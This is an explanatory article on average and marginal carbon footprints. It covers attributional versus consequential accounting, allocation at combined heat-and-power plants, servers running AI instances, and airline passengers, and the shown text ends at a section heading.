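# Marginal and average footprints: consequential and attributional accounting, and the scoring of many AI instances

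## What are average and marginal footprints?

An environmental footprint is the amount of environmental burden, such as carbon dioxide emissions, attributed to a product, a service or the person who uses it. The footprint is easy to define when one household runs its own diesel generator, because all the exhaust emissions are attributed to that household. Most systems, however, have many users. A power grid serves millions of homes, an airliner carries a few hundred passengers, and a server in a data center runs many programs at once. The average footprint of a user is the total burden divided by the number of users. The marginal footprint is the change in the total when one more user joins. The two figures can differ greatly, and for some products one is positive and the other negative.

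Average footprints go with attributional accounting, which divides the observed burdens of a system among its products or users, normally using average data. Marginal footprints go with consequential accounting, which estimates how a decision changes total burdens by comparing the world with the decision and the world without it. The names of the two methods come from life-cycle assessment, a technique for counting the environmental burdens of products, but greenhouse gas accounting for companies, projects and countries has the same division.

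### Life-cycle assessment and its unit

In a life-cycle assessment, an analyst counts the resources a product uses and the pollution it causes, from the extraction of raw materials through manufacture and use to disposal. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the general rules in *Environmental management* (2006), a standard it last confirmed in 2022. An assessment has four phases: setting the goal and scope, compiling an inventory of everything that enters and leaves the system, converting that inventory into impacts such as global warming, and interpreting the result. Products include services, such as a train journey or an hour of computing.

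Average and marginal footprints are both calculated per functional unit, which is the amount of service the analyst chooses as a yardstick. "The average per unit" and "one more unit" have no meaning until that unit is defined. The standard's example, reproduced in the Bahamas Bureau of Standards & Quality's *Environmental management* (2023), is drying hands. Comparing one paper towel with one electric dryer is useless because the dryer lasts for years, so the analyst picks a number of pairs of hands to dry and works out how much paper or hot air that takes. *Attributional & Consequential Life Cycle Assessment* (Schaubroeck, Schaubroeck and colleagues, 2021) gives a more tightly specified unit, white light of 1,500 lumens from a point source for 100 hours.

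A carbon footprint is essentially a life-cycle assessment that covers only greenhouse gases. ISO's *Greenhouse gases* (2018) contains the rules for products and limits them to one category of impact, climate change. Analysts usually convert methane and the other gases into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming, and give the total in kilograms of CO2 equivalent, or CO2e. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which publishes accounting standards for companies, has its own product standard. In February 2026 the two organizations named the members of a working group that will merge their product standards, according to XBRL International's *ISO and GHG Protocol advance joint product level GHG accounting standard*.

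### Two questions about one product

There are several definitions of the two methods. In *Attributional and Consequential Life Cycle Assessment*, Ekvall (2020) prefers those that Göran Finnveden and colleagues published in 2009. They say an attributional assessment describes "the environmentally relevant physical flows" into and out of a life cycle and its parts, while a consequential assessment describes how such flows "will change in response to possible decisions". Ekvall links the attributional definition to the question of how much of the world's environmental burden belongs to a product, and the consequential definition to the question of how that burden changes because people make and use the product.

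Some research questions are clearly attributional or clearly consequential. In *Digesting the alphabet soup of LCA*, Guinée, Cucurachi and colleagues (2018) list what impact a kilowatt-hour from the French grid had in 2006 as an attributional question, and what follows from an increased demand for wheat in Denmark as a consequential one. They also warn that this division overlooks studies that do not fit it.

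A rule fixes in advance which processes an attributional figure includes, usually those with some physical connection to the product, whereas a consequential figure must include every process that the decision changes, wherever it is, and can leave out the rest. *The differences between allocational and consequential greenhouse gas accounting* (Gillenwater, 2025) gives the example of an owner who replaces an oil-fired boiler with a heat pump before the boiler has worn out. The calculation excludes the building superintendent's drive to work, because the superintendent makes that drive either way.

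Comparisons over time differ as well. A company with an attributional inventory compares this year's emissions with those of an earlier year. Someone doing consequential accounting compares this year with the same year as it would have gone without the decision. That alternative year is the baseline, and nobody can observe it. Even a review of a finished project therefore contains a prediction, as Gillenwater points out. (Gillenwater also writes "allocational" where most life-cycle analysts write "attributional". The method is the same.)

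### How the distinction arose

Life-cycle assessments of similar things contradicted one another almost from the start. According to Ekvall, two disputes caused much of this. One was whether a study that includes electricity should use the average of all power plants or data for the plants that respond when demand changes. The other was how to divide the environmental burdens of a process with several products, such as a refinery, among those products. Ekvall traces the proposal for two separate kinds of assessment to a workshop in Leiden in December 1991 and to Bo Weidema's doctoral thesis of 1993. *Coupling attributional and consequential life cycle assessment* (Brander, Burrit and Christ, 2019) also begins its history with Weidema, who complained in 1993 that none of the published guidance took proper account of markets.

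The names "attributional" and "consequential" date from 2001. Brander and colleagues trace them to a three-day meeting that October, which Curran, Mann and Norris (2005) describe in *The International Workshop on Electricity Data for Life Cycle Inventories*. About 40 people attended, and both old disputes were on the agenda. Some writers had called attributional assessment "retrospective". In the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Market information in life cycle assessment* (2003), Weidema explains that "attributional" is the better word because people can argue about blame and responsibility for future burdens as well as past ones.

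The distinction was "somewhat of a revelation" for many in the field, according to *Six areas of methodological debate on attributional life cycle assessment* (Finnveden, Arvidsson and colleagues, 2022). But stating the goal of a study has mostly not settled which data and boundaries to use, as people had hoped it would. Experts still disagree, for example, about whether an environmental label on a product is attributional, because it describes the product, or consequential, because shoppers will act on it. The 2006 ISO standard describes both approaches in an annex without naming them.

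### A plant with two products

Ekvall's recurring example is a combined heat-and-power plant, which burns fuel to generate electricity and pipes heat to nearby buildings. To illustrate with round numbers, suppose such a plant burns natural gas and emits 48 tonnes of CO2 in a day while delivering 100 megawatt-hours each of electricity and heat. How large is the footprint of the heat?

In attributional accounting, the analyst divides the 48 tonnes between heat and electricity. This step, called allocation, requires a property that the two have in common. If the analyst uses energy content, the heat gets half, or 24 tonnes. If the analyst uses price and electricity sells for twice as much per unit, the heat gets a third, or 16 tonnes. A third option is exergy, the part of the energy that can do mechanical work. If a unit of this lukewarm heat holds a fifth as much exergy as a unit of electricity,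 the heat's share falls to 8 tonnes. Ekvall has some sympathy for using price, because people normally build and run plants for the expected profit, and suggests averaging prices over several years so that the footprint does not fluctuate with the market.

In consequential accounting, the analyst asks what happens when the district uses more heat. The plant burns more gas and sends more electricity to the grid, so some other power station can run less. The analyst expands the system to include that station and credits the heat with the emissions avoided there. If the station burns coal and emits 900 kilograms per megawatt-hour, the credit for 100 megawatt-hours is 90 tonnes, and the footprint of the heat is 48 minus 90, or minus 42 tonnes. The plant still emits 48 tonnes, but the negative figure means that total emissions are lower when the district takes its heat from this plant.

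| Treatment of the plant | CO2 for 100 MWh of heat |
|---|---|
| Partition by energy | 24 tonnes |
| Partition by price (electricity twice as dear) | 16 tonnes |
| Partition by exergy (heat one fifth of electricity) | 8 tonnes |
| Expansion, coal power displaced (900 kg/MWh) | −42 tonnes |
| Expansion, gas power displaced (350 kg/MWh) | 13 tonnes |
| Expansion, wind power displaced (0 kg/MWh) | 48 tonnes |

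The expansion figures all assume that demand for heat determines how much the plant runs, which may not be true. Ekvall separates three idealized cases. In the first, the operator can vary the output of one product while the others stay constant, and the analyst records how the plant's emissions change. In the second, the product under study is the main one, and the output of the others rises and falls with it, as in the calculation above. In the third, the product is a by-product. The plant would run the same without the new customer for heat, so its 48 tonnes drop out of the calculation, and the footprint depends on where the heat would otherwise have gone. If the operator was releasing it through a cooling tower, the footprint of using it is close to zero. If another customer was using it, that customer now needs a new source of heat, and the emissions of that source belong in the figure.

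Scottish whisky production has a real by-product of this kind. Brander (2021) writes in *The most important GHG accounting concept you may not have heard of* that distillers have begun to burn their grain residues in place of fossil fuel, which lowers the emissions in their company inventories. But livestock farmers used to feed those residues to their animals. They now buy more soy meal, which contributes to deforestation abroad, and distillers' inventories don't include the resulting emissions. A reader objected that the residues might instead have been left to rot and release methane, in which case burning them would reduce emissions, and Brander agreed. Whether a consequential analysis finds an increase or a decrease in emissions therefore depends on what would otherwise have happened to the residues, which the analyst has to reconstruct.

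Weidema argues in the Danish report that no objective line separates one product from the rest of an interconnected economy, so an attributional question must already assume a way of dividing emissions, as in "Given that we split by price, what is the heat's share?" The attributional figures in the table, 24, 16 and 8 tonnes, support this. The consequential figures vary much more, from minus 42 to 48, but which power station reduces its output is at least a matter of fact, though an analyst may have little chance of finding it out. Ekvall notes that more work on an attributional study brings it closer to an exact answer, whereas adding one more causal link to a consequential study can reverse the result. Ekvall concludes that consequential assessment is more accurate, but that attributional assessment is better on most other counts, including cost and resistance to abuse.

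Researchers disagree about how firmly the techniques are tied to the methods. Finnveden and colleagues think an analyst may subtract displaced production in an attributional study too, probably using average data for it. Schaubroeck and colleagues require partitioning whenever an attributional study covers a single product, because they want attributional footprints to add up to the total. For most purposes, the usual pairing of partitioning with attributional accounting and expansion with consequential accounting is good enough.

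### Average, marginal and incremental data

Let T(n) be the total burden of a system when it serves n users. The average footprint is T(n)/n. The marginal footprint is T(n) − T(n−1), the part of the total that would disappear if the last user left. When a change involves k users at once, the incremental footprint is the change per user, (T(n) − T(n−k))/k.

Ekvall distinguishes marginal from incremental data by whether the total burden rises almost linearly with demand. A change is marginal if it stays within a range where this holds, so that twice the added demand adds about twice the burden. Most products use so little electricity that their effect on the grid is marginal. A future fleet of electric cars would change the grid enough for the burden per kilowatt-hour to depend on the size of the fleet, so a study of it needs incremental data.

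The marginal footprint can be higher or lower than the average. Brander and colleagues describe a hypothetical market in which four producers supply 45 units. Producer A makes 10 units at 5 kg of CO2e each, B makes 10 at 7.5 kg, C makes 15 at 6 kg, and D makes 10 at 10 kg. The total is 315 kg, so the average is 7 kg per unit. But A, B and C are at full capacity, so only D can produce more, and the marginal footprint is 10 kg per unit. This holds even if a new buyer insists on A's product, because that displaces another customer and the extra unit still comes from D.

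### The server example

Computing tends to show the opposite pattern, with a marginal figure below the average, because a machine draws a good deal of power before it does any work. This example uses invented numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. A group of identical servers runs AI instances, which are running copies of an AI model. Each server has room for 50 instances and draws 500 watts whenever it is on, plus 10 watts for every instance on it. The operator packs the instances into as few servers as possible and switches off the empty servers.

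A thousand instances fill 20 servers. The servers draw 20 × 500 = 10,000 watts just for being on, and the instances add 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 watts, so T(1,000) is 20,000 watts and the average footprint is 20 watts per instance. If one instance is removed, its server stays on for the other 49 and still draws the 500 watts. The marginal footprint is therefore only the 10 watts that the instance added, half the average.

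| Instances removed | Servers still on | Power saved | Saving per instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 W | 10 W |
| 49 | 20 | 490 W | 10 W |
| 50 | 19 | 1,000 W | 20 W |
| 75 | 19 | 1,250 W | 16.7 W |
| 1,000 | 0 | 20,000 W | 20 W |

Power use changes linearly, as Ekvall's definition requires, only between 951 and 1,000 instances. When the fiftieth instance is removed, a whole server shuts down and the saving jumps. Adding instance number 1,001 also causes a jump, because all 20 servers are full and the operator must start another one, which adds 510 watts. The 10-watt figure applies only while the stock of running machines is fixed. Over a longer period, an operator buys and retires servers as demand changes, which is the difference between a short-run and a long-run margin.

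The bottom row of the table applies to someone who can close the entire service. Ekvall observes that this person's consequential calculation has to include the whole production system, and the burden per unit then equals the average. The owner, who can stop all thousand instances, saves 20 watts per instance, while a user who can stop one instance saves 10 watts.

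## Do individual footprints add up to the total?

In the server example, the thousand instances have average footprints of 20 watts each, which sum to the 20,000 watts that the servers draw. Their marginal footprints of 10 watts each sum to only half of that. The best argument for attributional accounting is additivity, which means that individual footprints sum to the total without gaps or double counting.

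### The uses of a sum

If footprints are additive, anyone can check their sum against a measurement. For example, we can calculate from fuel bills that the heat-and-power plant described earlier emits 48 tonnes of CO2 a day. If the heat customers report 24 tonnes and the electricity customers report 16, 8 tonnes are missing. No fuel bill can confirm a footprint of minus 42 tonnes, because that figure depends on what a coal plant elsewhere would have burned.

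Brander (2015), in *Response to "Attributional life cycle assessment"*, classes the greenhouse gas inventories that countries submit under the UN climate convention as attributional. The paper notes that in principle they sum to the world's human-caused emissions, apart from a few exclusions such as international aviation and shipping. The inventories therefore have to separate human-caused emissions from natural ones. Countries do this partly by assuming that whatever happens on unmanaged land would have happened anyway. The distinction hardly matters for fossil fuels, since almost none would burn without people.

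Carbon budgets also require footprints that add up to total emissions. Brander and colleagues cite an estimate that the world could emit between 550 and 1,300 billion tonnes of CO2 from 2011 to 2050 under a 2°C target. One method of setting company targets forecasts each sector's output, gives the sector part of the global budget, and converts that share into a target for emissions per unit of output. If the forecasts are right and every company meets its target, total emissions stay within the budget. Marginal footprints don't work for this because their sum can differ from total emissions. In the market with four producers, the marginal footprint is 10 kg per unit, so the footprints of 45 units would add up to 450 kg, while the producers actually emit 315 kg. If the budget were 315 kg, the marginal accounts would show an overshoot of 135 kg even though the producers had met it.

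Consequential studies do have a weaker kind of additivity. Brander and colleagues give the example of two studies, one of detergent and one of wastewater treatment. An analyst can estimate the effect of using more detergent, then the effect of treating more wastewater in a world where people already use the extra detergent, and add the two to get the effect of doing both. But the results of consequential studies of every product would not add up to the world's emissions.

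### Why marginal footprints do not sum

Many shared systems have a burden that stays the same however many people use them. Call this fixed burden F, and let c be the burden that each user adds. The total for n users is then

T(n) = F + cn.

The marginal footprint is T(n) − T(n−1) = (F + cn) − (F + c(n−1)) = c. The marginal footprints of all n users therefore sum to cn, which leaves F unassigned. The average footprint is c + F/n, so the average footprints of all n users sum to F + cn, which is the total.

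In the server example, the marginal footprints add up to 10,000 of the 20,000 watts. The other 10,000 watts (F), which the servers draw just by being on, are in nobody's marginal footprint.

Marginal footprints sum to the total, whatever the number of users, only if the total is proportional to use. To see why, suppose that they do sum, so that n × (T(n) − T(n−1)) = T(n). Rearranging this gives T(n)/n = T(n−1)/(n−1), which means that the average does not change when another user joins. If that holds for every n, the total must be some constant times n. The nearly straight line that Ekvall requires of a marginal change is therefore not enough for additivity. The line must also pass through zero. In that case the marginal and average footprints are the same and there is nothing to argue about. (Where the total rises faster than use, as on a congested road, marginal footprints sum to more than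 the total.)

The changes sum to the total if we assign each instance the power it added when it arrived. The first instance on an empty server adds 510 watts and the next 49 add 10 watts each, which makes 1,000 watts per server and 20,000 watts for all 20. The sum is right because each instance has a different baseline, which includes only the instances that arrived before it. But 20 of the instances now have footprints 51 times as large as those of the other 980, although all of them do the same work. Averaging each instance's added power over every possible order of arrival removes this unfairness and gives each instance 20 watts again. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value.

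### The 100 percent rule

A 2011 report by the UN Environment Programme and the Society of Environmental Toxicology and Chemistry made additivity part of the definition of attributional assessment. In theory, attributional assessments of all final products would sum to the burdens observed worldwide. Life-cycle analysts sometimes call this the 100 percent rule, and it matters because attributional assessments are so common. *Substitution modeling can coherently be used in attributional life cycle assessments* (Provost-Savard and Majeau-Bettez, 2024) cites a review of 2,687 assessments from 2014 to 2018, 94 percent of which were attributional.

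Finnveden and colleagues think the rule is wrong when it is stated for all products, as it usually is. An assessment of diesel includes making and burning the fuel. Assessments of a truck and of a waste collection service that uses the truck include the same fuel, so adding up all three counts it three times. A refinery also makes a dozen or so products besides diesel, and analysts who use different rules to divide its emissions among its products may together assign more or less than it emits.

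The Ecological Footprint traditionally assigns a product's whole life cycle to the consumer. When businesses began to calculate their own footprints, each included everything upstream in its supply chain. Lenzen, Murray and colleagues (2006) point out in *Shared producer and consumer responsibility* that adding one producer's footprint to those of other producers, or to the population's, then counts the same burdens more than once.

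The usual remedy is to add up only final products. Schaubroeck and colleagues define these as products that people consume directly and that play no part in the life cycle of another product, such as a drive for pleasure but not the gasoline it uses. Finnveden and colleagues accept that the rule can hold with this restriction, or inside one company that applies the same rules to everything it sells. They object that final products are hard to identify and that most assessments study other things. Schaubroeck (2023), in *Relevance of attributional and consequential life cycle assessment for society*, replies that the UN report had already restricted the rule to final products, and that a definition can be valid in theory even if it is hard to apply.

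Schaubroeck seems right about the definition, but someone who adds up published footprints from different analysts still can't expect a meaningful total. A data center operator is in a better position because it has a single list of users and can apply one rule to all of them.

Additivity also restricts which formulas an analyst can use. If an analyst assesses five apples and then two apples, the results must sum to the footprint of seven. A formula that multiplies the number of apples by a constant passes this test, but one that squares the number fails, because 25 + 4 is not 49. Schaubroeck and colleagues apply the same test to environmental damage, where current practice fails it. Smog, for example, forms when nitrogen oxides react with volatile organic compounds. Analysts normally calculate each pollutant's effect while holding the other at its background level, and the two results need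 not sum to the actual smog. Schaubroeck concludes in the 2023 review that nobody can yet carry out a fully consistent attributional assessment. This problem largely doesn't affect carbon footprints, because the analyst multiplies the quantity of each gas by a fixed factor and adds the results.

### Shares that sum and are still arbitrary

Individual shares can be wrong even when they add up to the correct total. The table below applies the energy and price keys to the heat-and-power plant again, this time for both products.

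| Allocation key | Heat | Electricity | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy for both | 24 t | 24 t | 48 t |
| Price for both | 16 t | 32 t | 48 t |
| Price for heat, energy for electricity | 16 t | 24 t | 40 t |
| Energy for heat, price for electricity | 24 t | 32 t | 56 t |

The first two rows both match the fuel bills, so the bills are no reason to prefer either. Any other division of the total would match them too, even one that assigns everything to the electricity. The last two rows show why Schaubroeck insists on one key for all the products of a process. If the heat company and the electricity company each choose the key that gives them the smaller footprint, neither footprint includes the remaining 8 tonnes.

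An allocation key can also contradict the physical facts. Schaubroeck and colleagues mention a sawmill that makes sawn wood and sawdust. Suppose the logs contain 100 kg of carbon, 40 kg of which ends up in the sawdust, and the sawdust brings in a tenth of the revenue. Allocation by price then assigns the sawdust only 10 kg of carbon, although burning it releases 40 kg. Allocation by mass gets the carbon right, but it also assigns the sawdust two fifths of the mill's diesel, although nobody would run a sawmill just to make sawdust. Schaubroeck and colleagues conclude that no key is superior, since each has its advantages.

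Some analysts avoid choosing an allocation key by subtracting the emissions of displaced production. Provost-Savard and Majeau-Bettez cite a survey in which 31 percent of self-declared attributional studies of multi-product systems did this. The common objection is that the footprints no longer add up to the total. For a plant that emits 48 tonnes, crediting the heat with 90 tonnes of avoided coal emissions gives it a footprint of 48 − 90 = −42 tonnes. If the electricity in turn gets credit for heat that gas boilers would otherwise have supplied, at an assumed 24 tonnes, its footprint is 48 − 24 = 24 tonnes. The two footprints then add up to −18 tonnes.

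Provost-Savard and Majeau-Bettez attribute this to contradictory assumptions. The first calculation assumes that demand for heat determines how much the plant runs, and the second assumes that demand for electricity does. If demand for heat determines it in both, the electricity can be assigned the 90 tonnes from the coal power it replaces. The heat's minus 42 tonnes and the electricity's 90 then add up to the plant's total of 48, so footprints calculated by subtraction can be additive. This method needs no allocation key, but the analyst has to decide which product's demand determines how much the plant runs and which power station its electricity displaces.

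### Brander's two steps

Even if attributional shares are partly a matter of choice, Brander and colleagues argue that a company using only consequential accounting would be unable to say what it is responsible for. A consequential assessment starts from a decision, and a company has too many possible decisions to list, including doing things it currently doesn't do and preventing harm by others. Predicting what any one decision would lead to is a separate difficulty.

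Some responsibilities are continuous rather than tied to a particular decision, such as parents' responsibility for their children. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this role responsibility. Brander and colleagues think producers may have a similar duty toward their supply chains. An attributional rule such as "all the processes in the physical supply chain" gives a company a limited list of burdens to manage.

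A company's attributional inventory cannot show how a decision changes total emissions. The company may reduce the emissions in its own inventory by shifting them to someone else's, and critics say US biofuel policy has a similar flaw. Brander and colleagues therefore propose that a company first draw up an attributional inventory and set a target for reducing it, then carry out a consequential assessment of each action it is considering.

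Their example is a food company that buys wild fish caught by bottom trawling, which damages the seabed. The company includes the trawling in its inventory and aims to halve the impact within two years. Switching to farmed fish would cut the inventory figure to zero at little extra cost. But the consequential assessment shows that other food companies would buy the wild fish instead, so the trawling would continue. The company decides to work with the trawler operator on less damaging gear.

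The two steps also deal with a conflict between two conditions that Rodrigues and colleagues set in 2006 for any measure of responsibility. The first is that everyone's responsibility should sum to the total burden. The second is that nobody's responsibility should fall unless the total burden falls. Average footprints meet the first condition but can break the second. Suppose 960 instances are running on the 20 servers and draw 19,600 watts, or about 20.4 watts each. When 40 more instances arrive, the total rises to 20,000 watts, but the average drops to 20. The original 960 instances have smaller footprints even though the servers use more power. Brander and colleagues meet the first condition with the inventory and the second with the consequential assessment.

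Schaubroeck and colleagues object that it makes no theoretical sense to couple methods that cover different effects, although one may inform the other. Brander and colleagues propose something close to this, since they keep the two calculations separate. Ekvall raised a harder problem with them, which is that a company may have to choose between an action that shrinks its own inventory and another that leaves the inventory unchanged but reduces total emissions more, such as developing a washing powder that lets customers wash at lower temperatures. Brander and colleagues suggest publishing the inventory as a gross figure, next to a net figure that includes reductions elsewhere. They concede that this would encourage the better action but not necessarily require it.

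### Three kinds of social responsibility

Brander and colleagues were responding to *Attributional or consequential Life Cycle Assessment* (Weidema, Pizzol and colleagues, 2018), which distinguishes value chain, supply chain and consequential responsibility, each with its own method of assessment. At a forum in Zürich, described in *LCA and decision making* (Frischknecht, Benetto and colleagues, 2016), Weidema proposed allocation by price for a company's value chain, allocation by mass for its physical supply chain, and consequential assessment for the effects of its own actions. This gives a company a reason to choose one allocation key over another, though it still has to decide which chain it is responsible for.

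Weidema and colleagues regard only consequential responsibility as compulsory. They find it inconsistent for a company to take responsibility for what its suppliers do while ignoring the consequences of its own actions. A company may also take responsibility for its value chain or supply chain, but it doesn't have to. On this view, a food company whose purchases don't affect the amount of trawling can choose whether to concern itself with the trawlers. Brander and colleagues think the company has a duty of care regardless of whether its purchases have an effect.

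Weidema, Pizzol and colleagues answered in *Social responsibility is always consequential* (2019) that their critics had not directly challenged the central conclusion. Brander and colleagues replied in *Attributional and consequential methods are both necessary for managing responsibility* (2019) that managing responsibility includes setting targets and the scope of responsibility, as well as making decisions.

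Brander and colleagues agree that only consequential methods are suitable for judging an action. Their argument about the number of possible decisions is weaker than it looks, because an inventory lists burdens and the company still has to think of things to do about them. It could shortlist actions by asking where it has influence, and Brander and colleagues themselves suggest removing from the inventory any impacts that the company cannot affect. The inventory may also direct attention to the wrong places. In *Party spoiler*, Weidema (2015) describes the launch of attributional guidelines for livestock farming, where speaker after speaker promised that the guidelines would reveal options for improvement. Weidema objected that they could not do so consistently, because allocation cuts off part of the system that a change would affect.

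The argument from budgets is much harder to answer. Weidema and colleagues point out that several people can take full responsibility for the same burden, so responsibility need not be conserved as mass is. This works well enough for decisions. In the server example, the users' individual decisions account for 10,000 watts, and the owner, who can close the whole service, accounts for all 20,000. Each figure is correct for the decision it describes, and the fixed 10,000 watts are now assigned to someone who can act on them. But the figures sum to 30,000 watts, so they can't be used to check whether the data center is within a power limit of, say, 25,000 watts. That check requires counting every watt exactly once. Brander and colleagues note that company inventories list direct emissions separately, so several companies can take responsibility for the same tonne while the direct emissions still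 sum to the total.

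## Does one more passenger change a flight's emissions?

An airliner resembles the servers in the earlier example because it burns most of its fuel however many people are on board, and each passenger adds a little. A passenger's footprint therefore has at least three reasonable values. The average footprint is the flight's emissions divided by the number of passengers. The short-run marginal footprint, which treats the schedule as fixed, is only the CO2 from the extra fuel needed to carry one more person. The long-run marginal footprint also accounts for the small chance that the booking leads the airline to add another flight, and most of the disagreement is about the size of that chance.

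### The weight of one person

*Fuel Economy as Function of Weight and Distance* (Steinegger, 2017) uses flight-planning software to calculate how much fuel airliners burn with different loads. Over 2,000 km, an Airbus A320 with no payload burns about 6,100 kg of fuel, and each kilogram of payload adds about 0.07 kg. Steinegger counts 105 kg per passenger, including 25 kg of luggage, so one more passenger adds 105 × 0.07 = 7.35 kg of fuel. Burning a kilogram of jet fuel releases about 3.15 kg of CO2, so the added weight causes about 23 kg of CO2 emissions.

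| 2,000 km in an A320 | Fuel | CO2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plane without passengers | 6,100 kg | 19,215 kg |
| 150 passengers and their luggage | 1,103 kg | 3,473 kg |
| Whole flight | 7,203 kg | 22,688 kg |
| Average per passenger | 48 kg | 151 kg |

The average footprint is more than six times the weight effect. If the plane is going to leave anyway and has an empty seat, a passenger who takes it adds 23 kg of CO2, and the other 128 kg would have been emitted without them.

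The 23 kg is a rough figure. Tables in *Economic Values Related to Aircraft Performance Factors*, which the US aviation regulator, the FAA, updated in 2024, give the extra fuel burned when a plane carries 500 more pounds for 1,000 nautical miles (1,852 km). The figure is 16 pounds of fuel for an A320 and 41 pounds for a Boeing 737-800, which works out at 11 kg and 27 kg of CO2 for a 105 kg passenger. The tables give only 9 pounds for the slightly longer 737-900, so they are probably not very precise, but in each case the emissions from the added weight are a small fraction of the average share per passenger.

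On long flights, the extra fuel needed to carry added weight grows faster than the distance, because the plane also has to burn fuel to carry the fuel it will need later. According to the FAA, a Boeing 777-300 carrying an extra 500 pounds burns 68 more pounds of fuel over 2,000 nautical miles and 210 more over 5,000. A passenger's weight therefore adds about 139 kg of CO2 on the longer flight, nearly as much as the average share per passenger on the 2,000 km route.

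### From one booking to one more flight

Airlines revise their schedules, so the short-run figure leaves something out. Let E be the emissions of a flight without passengers and w the weight effect of one passenger. A route with f flights and n passengers then emits

T = fE + nw.

If the route carries one more passenger, n rises by 1. Let p be the number of flights that the airline adds, on average, per extra passenger. The expected change in emissions is then

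w + pE.

On the 2,000 km route, w is 23 kg and E is 19,215 kg. If the airline keeps 150 passengers on each flight and adds flights in proportion to demand, p is 1/150, and the expected effect is 23 + 128 = 151 kg. This equals the average footprint, which is (E + 150w)/150, or w + E/150. The two figures differ for any other value of p.

| Flights added per extra passenger (p) | Expected CO2 (w + pE) |
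|---|---|
| 0 | 23 kg |
| 1 in 1,500 | 36 kg |
| 1 in 300 | 87 kg |
| 1 in 150 | 151 kg |
| 1 in 100 | 215 kg |

In the last row, the airline adds a flight for every 100 new passengers, so its planes end up emptier. The marginal footprint can therefore be higher than the average, although people arguing about flying usually assume it is lower.

### Small chances of large effects

One passenger can be counted as 1/150 of a flight, even though airlines schedule only whole flights, by the same reasoning Ekvall applies to electricity for lighting one house. The lighting uses very little electricity compared with the capacity of the power system, so a change in it is unlikely to trigger the construction of a power plant. If it does, the effect is far larger than the lighting's own consumption. Ekvall multiplies the small probability by the large outcome and gets an expected one kilowatt-hour a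 year of new capacity for each extra kilowatt-hour a year of consumption.

A flight works the same way if the airline adds one whenever the number of passengers has grown by 150. Of every 150 additional passengers, 149 add only their weight, and one sets off a flight that emits 19,215 kg. A traveler who has no idea which of the 150 they are should count a 1 in 150 chance of 19,215 kg, which is 128 kg. (The servers behaved like this too, with a jump at every fiftieth instance.)

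The philosopher Shelly Kagan made this argument about chickens in 2011, and Hedden's *Consequentialism and Collective Action* quotes the passage at length. A butcher does not order one more chicken each time a customer buys one. But there must be some number T such that every T-th purchase triggers an order for about T more chickens. Each customer then has a 1 in T chance of causing about T more chickens to be raised. Kagan admits that he does not know what T is, but the expected effect of each purchase is about one more chicken whatever the value of T.

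In *The environmental cost of flying*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, a reader suggests that one more passenger does little environmental harm because a ticket makes the plane only slightly heavier and hardly affects the number of flights. The reply is a short version of Kagan's argument that some traveler's ticket must be the one that changes the number of flights, and on average it could as easily be yours as anyone else's.

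Ekvall allows that extra demand may have no effect on capacity if there is already a large surplus and closing some of it is not a reasonable option, or if someone is expanding capacity for political or strategic reasons. Some air routes may fit the second description. If a government pays for two flights a day to a remote island regardless of how many people use them, p is close to zero and an islander's expected footprint is little more than w.

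### Slack in the schedule

Mark Budolfson objected to Kagan in 2018 that we often know we are far from a threshold. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of every month, sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and gives the rest to a neighbor who burns them in a stove. Richard would print more only if he sold over 18,000 in a month. A buyer who knows this can be nearly certain that one more sale will not affect the next print run, even though Richard prints more than one shirt for every shirt he sells.

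An airline can have the same kind of slack. Suppose a daily flight has 180 seats and has carried between 120 and 140 people for years, and the airline will add a second flight only if the average goes above 170. Then p is close to zero for the next passenger, so the expected footprint is about 23 kg instead of 151 kg.

Budolfson also doubts that the rare trigger has a large enough effect to make up for its rarity. Even if one purchase of beef raised the price of cattle by a cent, ranchers wouldn't necessarily breed many more animals. Many raise all the cattle their budget allows and respond to market changes by adjusting how much they feed the herd.

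Hedden replies that slack moves the thresholds further apart without removing them. If a purchase is half as likely to cross a threshold, the change it triggers should be about twice as large, so the expected effect stays the same. Ranchers may not react to a small fall in price this year, but lower profits leave them less to invest next year, and some will stop raising cattle. Hedden thinks Richard's customers escape Kagan's conclusion only because Budolfson's example lets them know both the threshold and the usual sales. Real customers know neither, and even industry experts could not work out the thresholds for chicken.

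Hedden concedes that if producers arrange their capacity so that demand stays well away from the thresholds, a customer can be sure of being far from one without knowing where it is. Hedden considers this unlikely in farming, where none of the many independent producers controls the total.

It seems much more likely in aviation. One or two airlines may control a whole route, and they see every booking and can change fares to keep the planes comfortably full. Their booking data resemble opinion polls, which Hedden notes voters can use to judge roughly how close an election is. But passengers don't normally see the booking data.

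Slack also can't keep p low indefinitely. If the number of passengers on a route doubles over twenty years and the planes are as full at the end as at the start, the number of flights (or the size of the planes) has doubled too. Averaged over all the added passengers, p must then have been 1/150, so if it was near zero for most of them, it was much higher for the few near a threshold. Slack lowers the average only if planes become permanently fuller. Average occupancy did rise from 63 percent in 1980 to 82 percent in 2019, but it has little room left to rise.

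For a traveler who knows nothing about the route, 1/150 is a sensible default. Someone who knows that the route runs half empty on a fixed schedule can justify a lower value, and someone who takes a nearly full last flight before Christmas should probably use a higher one.

### Thresholds in the climate

Philosophers also write about a second set of thresholds, between emissions and harm. *Vagueness and Making a Difference*, a post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, gives the transatlantic flight as a possible case where no single act makes the world worse, because there may be no exact point at which environmental damage occurs. This problem doesn't affect a carbon footprint itself, which measures a precise quantity, tonnes of CO2, but it matters when someone uses the footprint to argue that a trip is wrong.

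Budolfson argues that even a trip that pushes emissions over a climate threshold makes no real difference, since everybody else is emitting too and the world would have crossed the threshold a moment later. Nefsky points out in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations* that a single trip could decide whether the world crossed a threshold at all if global emissions happened to peak just as the world reached it. Nefsky grants that this is extremely unlikely, then poses a dilemma for anyone who relies on expected value. If the chance is too small to matter, they must excuse Ms. Lavish, who takes frequent weekend getaways and drives a large SUV for fun. If the chance is large enough to condemn one of Ms. Lavish's drives, they must also condemn a drive with the same total emissions by Ms. Green, who lives frugally and occasionally drives out to go hiking.

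The marginal footprint of a flight on a given route, w + pE, is also the same for someone's first trip in two years as for a frequent flier's fortieth this year. Blaming the frequent flier more for that particular trip therefore requires a different argument.

### How airlines respond to demand

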